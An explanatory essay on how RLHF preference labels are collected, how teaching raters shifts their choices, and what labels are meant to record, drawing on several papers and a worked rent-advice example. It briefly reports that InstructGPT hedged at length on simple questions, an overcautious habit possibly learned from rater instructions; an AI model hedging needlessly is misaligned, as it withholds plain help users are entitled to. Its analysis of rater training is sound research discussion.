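# What makes one preference label better than another when there is no correct answer

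## Preference labels, reward models and how raters are taught

Developers of AI chatbots train them partly by paying people to compare answers. A person reads a question and two answers written by a language model, then marks one answer as better. That mark is a preference label, and the person who gives it is a rater (researchers also write annotator, labeller or crowdworker). The designers are the people who write the instructions, choose the raters and decide what happens to the labels. They use thousands of labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, and then adjust the chatbot until it produces answers that score well. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

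Designers ask raters to compare answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Designers also commonly teach raters before labeling begins. It is fairly easy to establish how this teaching affects the labels when a question has a correct answer, and much harder when it has none.

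### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user with a job offer in another city asks a model whether she should move and what rent costs there. The model produces two answers.

Answer A is three blunt sentences: move if the new salary covers the rent; a one-bedroom flat costs about 1,400 a month; if the salary doesn't cover that, stay put. The rent figure is correct. Answer B is four paragraphs long and much warmer. It opens with how hard it is to leave friends behind, covers what she might want to weigh, suggests a visit before she decides, and puts the rent at 1,300, which is slightly wrong.

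When a rater picks one of two answers, her views on tone, thoroughness and a small factual slip are combined into a single label and can't be separated afterwards. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes this as the basic difficulty of training on preferences. Raters weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, but the data record only which answer they chose. A label can be ambiguous even when one answer is plainly wrong. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a running example in which two models are asked who is president of South Africa. One answered Jacob Zuma, who had already left office. The other correctly answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, but the label alone doesn't show whether the name or the advice decided it. Lambert also points out that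 every answer in a comparison may be wrong, and the chosen one only better than the others.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the rest of the process into four steps. Raters rank answers, and designers combine the rankings where several people judged the same answers. The designers then train a reward model on the result and use that model to adjust the chatbot. They often skip the second step because each extra label costs money. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most comparisons in its data had only one labeller. The project used about 40 contractors and some 33,000 reward-model prompts to produce InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To get more comparisons from each prompt, the researchers had raters rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

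A reward model is usually made from a language model. The designers replace its last layer, which picks words, with one that outputs a single number, and train it to give the chosen answer of each pair a higher number than the rejected one. The chatbot then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scores thousands of these answers in place of the raters, who never saw the prompts and don't read the answers during training.

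A reward model is only trustworthy on answers that resemble those it learned from, so designers limit how far training can change the chatbot. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the trained model drifted from the model it started as. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but they still depend on the same labels.

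The labels have a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### From votes to scores

The link between labels and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

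Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and P is the chance that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give a chance of one half. Turned round, the formula becomes

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

so the gap between the scores equals the logarithm of the odds.

Say 100 raters judge the rent pair and 60 choose B. The odds in favour of B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41, so answer B should score about 0.41 higher than answer A. A 75/25 split would give a gap of 1.10 and a 90/10 split 2.20. If all the raters chose B, the gap would grow without limit.

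Training reaches the 0.41 gap between the two scores by trial and correction. For each label, the loss is −ln of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If p is its probability for B, the average loss over the hundred labels is −0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.6. Adding ten points to every score would change none of the probabilities, so only the gap matters. Designers can therefore set the zero point where they like; Stiennon and colleagues put it at the average score of the human-written summaries in their data.

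*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) spells out an assumption that most projects make without stating it: some share of a population prefers B, and each label is a random draw from that population. But the same 60 per cent split would arise if every rater were torn and picked B six times in ten, or if sixty people always wanted warmth and forty never did. The gap is 0.41 either way. When designers buy only one label per pair, they see a single vote for A or B instead of a split, and the reward model has to infer the odds from similar pairs.

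The last stage of training can then greatly amplify a modest majority. In the reward that Stiennon and colleagues used, the penalty for drifting had a weight of 0.05. If training reached the exact optimum of that reward, a gap of 0.41 would multiply the odds of producing B rather than A by 1.5 to the power of 20, or roughly 3,300. This is not a forecast, because real training runs stop well short of the optimum and real reward models are noisy. Still, a system trained on a 60/40 split may give the blunt answer far less than 40 per cent of the time, perhaps almost never.

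### How designers teach raters

Stiennon and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they taught raters to pick the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post. They first did many comparisons themselves, then hired a few raters and discussed the disagreements, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group.

The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Qualities higher on the list counted for more, though the researchers warned that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". They wrote that raters would learn to weigh the qualities through practice and feedback.

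New raters saw a worked comparison and then did a paid practice round. On some pairs, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters who worked quickly enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Example comparisons like these, with answers and often reasons, make up a teaching set. Some researchers have an algorithm pick the examples, which is called machine teaching.

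Teaching continued after that. Between 10 and 20 per cent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers could show raters the cases on which they had disagreed. There was also a chat room for hard cases, as well as office hours and occasional video calls. The researchers had raters write down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the original post, which revealed ambiguities they would have missed if they had already known the story. This exercise seems different in kind from the corrections, because it changes what a rater notices but leaves the choice to her.

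Instructions alone can determine which answer a rater chooses. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluation of the models. In the rent example, a rater might find B somewhat more helpful and A slightly more truthful. She should choose B under the training priorities and normally A under the evaluation priorities, even though her opinion of both answers stays the same.

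The evaluation instructions also had an exception. Raters were to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice or a loan application. It's unclear whether this exception covers the rent pair. An error of 100 a month looks slight, but moving house for a job may or may not be high-stakes, and people would argue about whether four kind paragraphs are "much" more helpful than three correct sentences. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to use their best judgment in such cases.

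What raters are taught can affect how the finished model behaves. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions were one cause, though they did not test this. They had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, so raters may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference.

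Commercial data collection in 2026 works similarly, but through a supplier. According to Lambert, the buyer and the supplier agree on long documents full of corner cases and priorities, and a typical contract runs for about six weeks. The early weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the data from those weeks.

### Human labels beside AI labels

Many preference labels now come from language models rather than people. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes one method, in which researchers give a model an instruction, the text and two candidate answers, then measure the probabilities it assigns to replying "1" or "2". They can add example comparisons with reasons, and one version of the instruction resembled the detailed guidance that human raters get.

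*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that low cost is a large part of the appeal of AI labelling. Lambert adds in *Lecture 7* that it is faster, and notes that AI-made training data only became workable with models of GPT-4's class. AI may also judge some material better than people do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) rates language models as more reliable than its human raters on mathematics and coding. The same project compared several labelling methods with an original set of human labels. Its best method, in which people worked with AI tools, matched those labels on 93 per cent of the uncontroversial pairs and 84 per cent of the potentially controversial ones.

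People still label preference data, though. In his course slides, Lambert describes a mixed picture in which academic work finds that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading companies guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders don't know what balance of human and AI labels went into the latest models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

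### What "better" could mean

Teaching raters is older than chatbots, and its success is easy to define in other kinds of labelling. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) taught workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to tell butterflies from moths. In the lesson, workers guessed what each photograph showed and then learned the right answer. The test was ten new photographs with no feedback. Across 300 workers, those taught by the researchers' algorithm made fewer mistakes on the test than those who had no lesson, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01).

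"Better after teaching" here means right more often. The researchers wanted workers to learn a particular rule, and they left the few photographs that didn't fit it out of the lessons. But a bad rule would still have shown up in the test, because an insect's species doesn't depend on what the teacher believes.

One part of the rent pair works the same way, since anyone can look up what flats cost, but the rest does not. If 60 of 100 raters choose B before a lesson and only 30 choose it afterwards, thirty people may have learned to check the figure, or they may have learned that the designers like short answers. The labels would be identical in both cases, and there is no correct choice to compare them with.

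One answer is that trained raters give better labels. Untrained raters may skim, miss errors or misunderstand the task, and training helps them judge more carefully and by the same criteria. Stiennon and colleagues began keeping in close contact with their raters after an earlier project produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers thought were fairly poor.

The opposing answer is that teaching raters brings their labels closer to the designers' own view, and that designers call this quality because they are the ones who measure it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment that taught people to compare behaviour in a simple grid world by one of two rules, after which their choices came closer to the rule they had learned. Ouyang and colleagues concede that they aligned InstructGPT partly to their own preferences, since they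 wrote the instructions and answered the raters' questions about difficult cases.

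## What a preference label is supposed to record

Nobody can say whether a lesson has improved the labels until the designers choose what the labels should match. A label could stand for the designers' own opinion, record a fact about rents, sample the public's taste or count as a vote.

In a June 2026 paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Coyne sorts the possible targets of a label by the rater's role. He calls the three roles extension, evidence and authority.

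### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge thousands of pairs. A rater should choose the answer the designers would have chosen, even if she prefers the other one. If the designers disagree with her about a pair, she is wrong by definition, and they have no reason not to overrule her.

When a rater's choice serves as evidence, it can give the designers a reason to change their minds, because she may know something they don't. She may know a fact, such as what a flat costs. Or she may help them learn what some population believes or likes, either because she judges other people's tastes well or because she belongs to a representative sample, as in an opinion poll.

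If raters have authority, their labels matter because of who gave them, just as a citizen's vote counts whether or not she voted wisely. The designers then have a reason to act on a label without first deciding that it is correct, whereas an expert's label matters because it is probably right. Coyne compares raters with authority to a small legislature whose decisions bind the developers.

Each role calls for a different kind of labelling project. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to the rent pair.

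| Role | Whom to hire | How to word the question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to choose as the designers would | Which answer best fits our guidelines? | Designers' own answers; agreement among raters | Majority label |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, which rent is right? | Agreement among raters | Majority label, usually |
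| Evidence about a population's views | A representative sample, or good judges of its views | Which answer would most users prefer? | Neither designers' answers nor agreement | Percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Which answer should the system give? | Neither designers' answers nor agreement | By a fair rule, perhaps majority vote |

The difference between applying the designers' standard and reporting one's own views matters most when checking raters' work. If raters are supposed to reproduce the designers' answers, it makes sense to grade them against those answers. If the designers want to know what a population thinks, screening raters this way excludes the people whose views the designers lack. Agreement among raters is a good sign when they are all applying one standard, but a well-run poll of a divided population should show disagreement.

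How labels should be combined also depends on what they record. In the extension role, a 60/40 split is noise around one opinion, and a majority label is usually enough. When labels record facts, a majority can be more reliable than any single rater. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 raters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. When labels record a population's views, the 60/40 split is the finding, and a majority label would discard it. Under authority, the combining rule has to be fair to the people represented, which may mean giving extra weight to minority groups.

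### One lesson judged by four targets

Suppose the designers prefer answer A, the blunt one with the correct rent. They show their raters ten example comparisons in which the shorter answer always wins, with a note that padding wastes the user's time. The raters then judge the rent pair, and the share choosing B falls from 60 to 30 per cent.

If the raters' job is extension, the lesson succeeded. Before it, 40 of the 100 labels matched the designers' choice, and now 70 do.

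If the labels are evidence about what users like, and the raters were a fair sample of users before the lesson, then the lesson has biased the data. The original labels implied a score gap of 0.41 in favour of B, and the new ones imply a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, in favour of A. The reward model would learn that people prefer the blunt answer by more than two to one, although the users never had the lesson and still prefer the warm one.

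The effect on factual accuracy is harder to judge. More raters now choose the answer with the correct rent, but they may be right by luck, because the lesson was about length and the long answer might have the correct figure in the next pair. A shared lesson could also undermine the independence that the jury theorem requires. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real votes almost never satisfy the theorem's original assumptions, though weaker versions exist. If a bad lesson cut each rater's chance of being right from 60 to 40 per cent, a majority of 101 raters would be right only about 2 per cent of the time, even if they still judged independently.

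If the raters are supposed to have authority, the designers have told the voters how to vote.

A different lesson could do less damage if the designers only handed out a list of local rents and left the choice to the raters. The list should help with the facts, and it needn't weaken anyone's authority, since jurors also hear evidence before they vote. Its effect on the labels as evidence of users' views depends on whether the designers want to know what users like on a first reading or what they would like if they knew that one figure was wrong. Coyne's scheme doesn't specify which, and the two can differ a lot because someone who reads answer B may never discover the error.

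### Which roles can go together

Coyne holds that extension and authority contradict each other. Raters have authority only if their judgment is independent of the designers'. Designers destroy that independence when they select raters for agreement, calibrate them with worked examples and overrule them when they deviate. So a company can't teach raters its preferred choices in the usual way and also present those raters as representatives of the public.

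Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they involve different standards. A rater who thinks users want warmth but knows the designers want brevity can't satisfy both with one choice. Coyne makes an exception for designers whose own aim is to track an outside standard, such as real rents or a community's view of what is offensive. If they want the labels to match real rents, whatever they believe the rents to be, a faithful rater will look up the rents. They should hire her for her knowledge of the market rather than her similarity to them.

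The exception is sensible but easy to stretch, because almost any designer will say that she wants answers that are truly helpful and not just ones she likes. One practical test is whether the designers ever decide that a careful rater who disputes their answer is right. This should sometimes happen if they are tracking something other than their own opinions. If they correct the rater every time, it is hard to see how their project differs from plain extension.

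Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to juries. In his account, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to reach the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. But a rater might still feel torn between finding the right answer and speaking for her community.

### What goes wrong when designers confuse the roles

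One of the three failures Coyne describes is self-defeat, in which one part of a project works against another. Designers who want to learn a community's standards but dismiss raters for disagreeing with them are discarding part of the sample they paid for. Coyne finds milder cases in well-known projects. In one, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves but also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel.

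Fragmentation happens when unclear instructions leave raters to guess their role. One rater might choose A because she thinks the company likes brevity, while another chooses B because she thinks users would prefer it. A third might choose A because she checked the rent. The reward model then learns from answers to three different questions as if they were answers to one. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters so often disagree, but he doesn't test the idea.

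Coyne considers misattribution especially serious. A company misattributes labels when it presents them as the findings of experts or the will of the public, although its designers' views largely determined them. After the lesson about padding, the company could truthfully announce that seven in ten raters preferred the direct answer, without mentioning that it had taught them to. Coyne likens this to what other philosophers call agency laundering. If the blunt advice later harms someone, responsibility seems to lie partly with the raters, though the designers kept most of the control. Ouyang and colleagues avoided misattribution by being open about their influence on InstructGPT.

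### Splitting the judgment

Coyne advises designers to collect separate labels for separate qualities and give raters the role that suits each one. Raters should normally supply evidence about facts when a standard holds regardless of what anyone believes. When a community's attitudes set the standard, as with offensiveness, raters should supply evidence about those attitudes. When reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the matter, the labels can't serve as evidence, so designers have to choose between extension and authority.

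For the rent pair, people who know the local market could check the figure, and a sample of users could judge whether the lines about leaving friends sound kind or patronising. Coyne would let the designers choose the general tone, since the product and the reputation are theirs. It is less obvious who should decide whether a chatbot ought to tell a stranger to move. A company might see that as a product decision, while others might want the public to have a say.

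Even a question with a factual answer can fall under authority in this scheme. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the decision to refuse needs democratic input. This is debatable, because a representative panel could then vote to withhold a plain fact.

Splitting the task also doesn't settle how much a wrong figure should count against a kind tone. Coyne concedes this, but replies that a single overall label involves the same weighing without showing it. He adds that designers can also ask which role should set the weights. That seems right, but the designers still decide whom to ask.

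### Can paid raters have authority?

Coyne thinks a group of raters can acquire authority over designers if the raters are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers consent to be bound by the group's choices, which they seldom do explicitly. In his view, a lone rater has no authority merely because she does the job. Designers recruit and pay raters and can dismiss them, but he doesn't think this rules out the group's authority, since governments also create agencies that make decisions independently of them or even supervise them.

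The comparison holds only if the designers leave the judgment to the raters. A company could show that it intends to do so by choosing raters at random, not screening them for agreement, and promising in advance to act on results it dislikes. An ordinary labelling contract involves none of these steps, so most paid raters probably have no authority in Coyne's sense, though some future panel could have it.

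Steingrüber and Baum separate the technical problem of making an AI system follow norms from the problem of deciding which norms it should follow, and they treat RLHF as a solution to the technical one. The training works the same way whether experts or the affected public decide what the labels should contain, so hiring more raters doesn't make a system democratic. A representative panel might still settle norms through its labels, but then someone has to justify the panel's procedure, because even a simple rule like equal votes rests on norms that some of the people affected could reasonably reject.

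Steingrüber and Baum also doubt that every imposed value needs democratic approval. They think the main worry is that users will be coerced, which depends on whether users have easy alternatives. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce its owner if she can buy it herself or use another assistant. By that standard, a chatbot that gives blunt housing advice doesn't coerce anyone, and its designers could follow their own taste. The case for public input would be stronger if every available chatbot had the same restrictions.

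### What "choose the more helpful answer" leaves open

Some instructions, such as "choose the more helpful answer", are vague enough to fit any role. Coyne classifies published projects mainly by how their designers describe and justify them, so an outsider can often work out the role even when the instruction is vague. For instance, if the designers grade raters against answers the designers gave themselves, the role looks like extension. But a rater who sees only the instruction can't work this out, and may learn the role only when someone corrects her.

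Small changes in the question can change what people record. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed participants outfits, meals, dogs and online comments, 2,000 of each. For every item, 20 people said whether it had certain features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Another 20 saw a rule against those features and said whether the item broke it. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone in the first group reported at least one forbidden feature, so both questions should have given the same result. The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs. The factual question generally produced more violations. Telling people about the setting, such as an office or school, didn't remove the difference. Participants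 judged single items rather than pairs of chatbot answers, but a word like "helpful" leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

Published replies to Coyne are hard to find, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account of what raters do. It compares them to judges, who need discretion when principles conflict or give no guidance. In the rent pair, A is more accurate and B is kinder, so a rater told only to pick the better answer has to decide which quality matters more. The researchers took 21 principles from another project and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which answer each principle favoured in pairs from two safety datasets. Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, human raters still chose the other answer in 28.9 per cent of cases in Anthropic's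 harmlessness data and 14.4 per cent in the other dataset.

Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but whether they are depends on what the labels are meant to record. The 28.9 per cent would be an error rate if the 21 principles were the designers' policy, but it could be a discovery about people if the designers wanted to learn what people think. It could also reflect mistakes by GPT-4o, which judged how the principles applied. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time, presumably because it was also the judge, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from another company, went against it in 9.3 per cent of the harmlessness cases.

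*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes a target that Coyne's table doesn't list separately: the standards appropriate to an assistant's role. A model can learn those standards from labels, and a rater's liking for warmth matters only as far as a good assistant should be warm. This target fits most easily under evidence, though people who disagree about the rent pair may also disagree about what a good assistant is. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) instead treats each label as a claim made from a particular social position, and recommends that designers sometimes record the experience behind it. Such records would be of little use for extension, but they could help designers see whose views a set of labels contains.

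All these accounts assume that a rater has a judgment to record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from cues in the question. If so, a rater who had no view about warmth before she saw the rent pair may take one from the worked examples.

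## How teaching examples change what raters choose

When designers show a rater a worked example, she sees which answer won but often has to guess why. If a short, friendly and accurate answer beats a long, cold and inaccurate one, she could conclude that the designers want accuracy, warmth or brevity, and her later labels will depend on her guess.

In machine teaching, an algorithm starts with a rule and picks the examples that should teach it to a learner quickly. Zhou, Nelakurthi and He (2018), in *Unlearn What You Have Learned*, call this the inverse of machine learning, in which an algorithm starts with examples and searches for the rule behind them.

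### How STRICT picks a lesson

Before a lesson can start, Singla and colleagues' method, STRICT, needs a small set of images with known labels, a list of rules that workers might be using, and one rule that counts as correct.

The researchers based the list on how workers labelled images. For the butterfly task, 60 workers labelled 160 photographs, and software estimated the rule each worker seemed to follow. Some, for instance, tended to mistake certain moths for butterflies. The researchers drew 15 of these rules at random and added a target rule, the one that best separated butterflies from moths.

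STRICT assumes that a learner starts with some rule and keeps it as long as the correct answers agree with it. When an answer contradicts her rule, she drops it and draws another at random. She is less likely to draw a rule that has already made mistakes, because each mistake multiplies that rule's weight by

1 / (1 + exp(α × c))

Here c is how confidently the rule gave its wrong answer, and α is how strongly the learner reacts to mistakes. With α at 2, the value the researchers used for real workers, a mistake made with a confidence of 1 cuts a rule's weight to 12 per cent, while a borderline mistake, with a confidence of 0.1, cuts it only to 45 per cent. Older models of teaching assumed that learners discard a rule for good after one mistake, which matches the formula as α grows without limit.

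Ideally, the teacher would find the smallest set of examples that brings the learner's expected error below some limit. The researchers proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. STRICT therefore builds the lesson one example at a time, always choosing the example that removes the most weight from the wrong rules. Rules that disagree with the target more often count for more. The researchers also proved that this shortcut needs a near-minimal number of examples. In practice, STRICT started with easy images and moved on to harder ones without being programmed to.

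The human results are now mostly of historical interest. In addition to the butterfly task, there were two others, in which 780 workers sorted invented insects into two species and 520 looked for an endangered woodpecker. On both, workers taught by STRICT made fewer errors on new images than workers who had no lesson (p < 0.001). The evidence that STRICT beat randomly chosen examples was weaker (p = 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers). The experiments are therefore better evidence that lessons help than that it matters how the examples are chosen. Zhou and colleagues later designed a method for learners who forget, in which recent examples count for more and the teacher adapts the sequence to each person.

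Both methods assume that the teacher knows the correct rule. STRICT measures a learner's error by how often she departs from the target, so it cannot detect a bad target. Dropping the few insect photographs that contradicted the target did little harm. Dropping contradictory preference pairs could do more, because they may be the ones where designers made an exception to their own rule. Designers who usually put accuracy first, but once forgave a slightly wrong rent in an otherwise excellent answer, would have to drop that pair. Their raters would then learn a stricter rule than the designers hold.

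### One rater, two lessons

The mathematics also works when there is no correct rule. Suppose a rater follows one of three rules. There is a 0.5 chance that she thinks longer answers are better, a 0.3 chance that she goes by accuracy, and a 0.2 chance that she goes by warmth. Assume that an example has a likelihood of 0.9 under a rule that fits it and 0.1 under a rule that doesn't. We update by multiplying each rule's chance by the example's likelihood under that rule, then dividing by the total of these products so that the results add up to one.

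In the opening example of her lesson, the winning answer is more accurate and warmer but shorter. The products are 0.05 for length, 0.27 for accuracy and 0.18 for warmth. Dividing each by their total, 0.50, gives 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36.

The designers might show the rater an example in which the winning response is more accurate but shorter and colder than the losing one, or an example in which the winner is warmer but shorter and less accurate.

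| | Length | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the opening example | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Then an example that fits only accuracy | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Or an example that fits only warmth | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

Then she judges the rent pair. Answer A is more accurate, and answer B is longer and warmer, so she picks A only if she goes by accuracy. Her chance of picking A was 30 per cent before the lesson. It is 91 per cent after the lesson in accuracy and 14 per cent after the lesson in warmth, although the two lessons share their opening example and differ in only one pair. A reward model trained on many raters like her would score A 2.36 points above B if they had the accuracy lesson, and 1.82 points below B if they had the warmth lesson.

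An efficient teacher would skip the opening example, because it fits two rules. One example that fits only the accuracy rule would raise that rule's probability from 0.30 to 0.79, and a second would raise it to 0.97. A teacher who wanted to teach the warmth rule instead could do almost as well. Zhou and colleagues list tutoring as an application of machine teaching, along with data poisoning, in which an attacker supplies training examples meant to corrupt a model.

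Unlike the rater in this calculation, real raters may mix rules or decide that the designers got an example wrong. The calculation also doesn't specify what the 0.91 is a belief about. The rater may have come to think that accuracy matters more, or she may still love long answers but have worked out what her employer wants. She would give the rent pair the same label in either case.

### Teaching people to judge a delivery van

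The April 2026 version of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports a direct test of whether lessons change preference labels. Participants watched a van cross a grid. The van lost one point for an ordinary move and 50 for hitting a sheep, and it gained one for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned these values and then compared pairs of short paths, most three moves long. Because the researchers had set the points, they could check whether a reward learned from the labels made the van drive well.

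The researchers tried to move people towards one of two rules. Partial return is the sum of the points earned on the path itself, and most RLHF work assumes that people judge by it. Regret is how far the path fell short of the best the van could have done:

regret = best score from the start − (points on the path + best score from where the path ends)

Partial return and regret can favour different paths. Suppose the van is six moves from its destination and could finish with 45 points. One path heads straight there, losing 3 points and leaving 48 still to earn, so its regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0. Another path detours to collect a coin, losing 2 points and leaving 44 to earn, so its regret is 45 − (−2 + 44) = 3. The detour is better by one point under partial return, but the direct path is better by three under regret. Given these gaps, the formula that links scores to choices predicts that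 73 per cent of raters would choose the detour under partial return, while 95 per cent would choose the direct path under regret.

The researchers use a lottery to illustrate the difference between the two rules. A winning ticket is better than a losing one by partial return, but under the regret rule, buying the ticket was a mistake whether or not it won.

They tried three interventions. In one, they displayed each path's score or regret next to it, without telling anyone to use the number. In another, they trained people to apply a rule. In the third, they only changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". Each experiment had a control group that didn't receive the intervention.

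| Intervention | Rule | People (taught / control) | Labels matching the rule (control → taught) | Shift towards the rule | Learned reward, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 49% → 75% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Number displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | 56% → 76% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 54% → 76% | p < 0.01 | Worse |
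| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 69% → 75% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60% → 86% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 73% → 73% | Not significant | Better |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 55% → 65% | p < 0.05 | Better |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 70% → 69% | Not significant | Better |

The p-values come from tests of how probable the labels were under each rule, a Mann-Whitney test for the displayed numbers and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for the rest. In every control group in the table, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, so partial return, which most RLHF work assumes, was the less natural rule.

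During training, people learned to calculate the number for their rule and practised on three paths with feedback. They judged six pairs however they liked, heard the rule and saw a detailed example, and then judged six more pairs with feedback. Next, the researchers explained how not to choose and gave them another six pairs, again with feedback. Each person then labelled 50 pairs without help.

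The question also differed between the groups. The researchers asked trained people which path had the highest "score so far" or "biggest possible final score", but asked the control group which path they preferred. The results therefore combine the effect of the training with the effect of the question, and someone who calculates a score correctly hasn't necessarily changed their preference. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, people trained on partial return gave a rating of 4.2 on a seven-point scale, just above the midpoint, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret. In both groups, about three-quarters of the labels followed the taught rule.

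The p-values for training are probably too low, because they count one person's 50 labels as 50 separate observations, although each group had only ten people. The researchers also discarded data from people who failed a comprehension check or who ever preferred a path that ended at a sheep. This removed nine of 19 people in the control group and nine of 19 in the partial-return group, but only one of 11 in the regret group. Learning to calculate regret may also have helped people understand the game. The researchers thought any such effect of their lessons was minor, because each group's labels fitted its own rule best. If one group had simply understood the game better, its labels should have fitted both rules best.

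### When a lesson doesn't carry over

Designers usually want raters to apply a lesson to new material. In a follow-up, the researchers taught people with the van and then had them judge a spaceship game with different points. Training in partial return still affected their judgments, but training in regret did not.

The researchers suspect that fatigue is why training people on regret didn't lead them to apply it more often. Those people found it harder to concentrate than the partial-return group did, averaging 2.4 against 1.2 on a scale where 7 is very difficult. But 2.4 is close to the easy end, and difficulty with the calculation seems at least as likely an explanation. They rated their ability to work out the number at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 in the partial-return group. There was also less room to improve, because 73 per cent of the control group's labels already matched regret.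 Their agreement with the rule averaged 6.6 out of 7, so raters can evidently endorse a rule without applying it more often.

Rewording the question could also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would judge by the outcome, including luck. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly moved people towards judging by regret, which measures the quality of the decisions.

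### Closer labels and a worse reward

People trained on partial return conformed to it much more closely, but the reward learned from their labels did comparatively badly. The researchers fitted a reward to the labels using the partial-return formula and had a simulated van follow it. They called its driving near-optimal if it got more than 90 per cent of the way from random to perfect driving, which happened less often with the trained group's labels than with the control group's. The paper concludes that all the training improved the learned reward, but its table of results contradicts this for the partial-return training.

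An appendix gives the probable reason. When two paths both have three moves, adding two points to every move adds six to both totals and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Labels on such pairs therefore can't show whether a move loses a point or earns one. If moves lose points, the van should hurry to its destination, but if they earn points, it may do best to drive around forever. Only pairs in which one path ends sooner than the other can show which is true, because the longer path then collects the extra points more often.

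In the experiment with displayed numbers, the researchers had picked such pairs by hand. For the training experiment, they generated paths from random moves to make the data more realistic, and one path ended early in only 72 of the 500 pairs. They then added 50 pairs in which one path reached the destination early and had a computer label them by the partial-return rule. With these pairs added, the learned rewards produced near-optimal driving more often for every group, so the problem came at least partly from which pairs people saw.

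The people trained on regret had learned to count the points still to be earned as well as those on the path itself. The partial-return formula counts only the points on the path, but fitting it to these people's labels still produced rewards that worked well. The researchers mention a possible mathematical explanation but do not test it.

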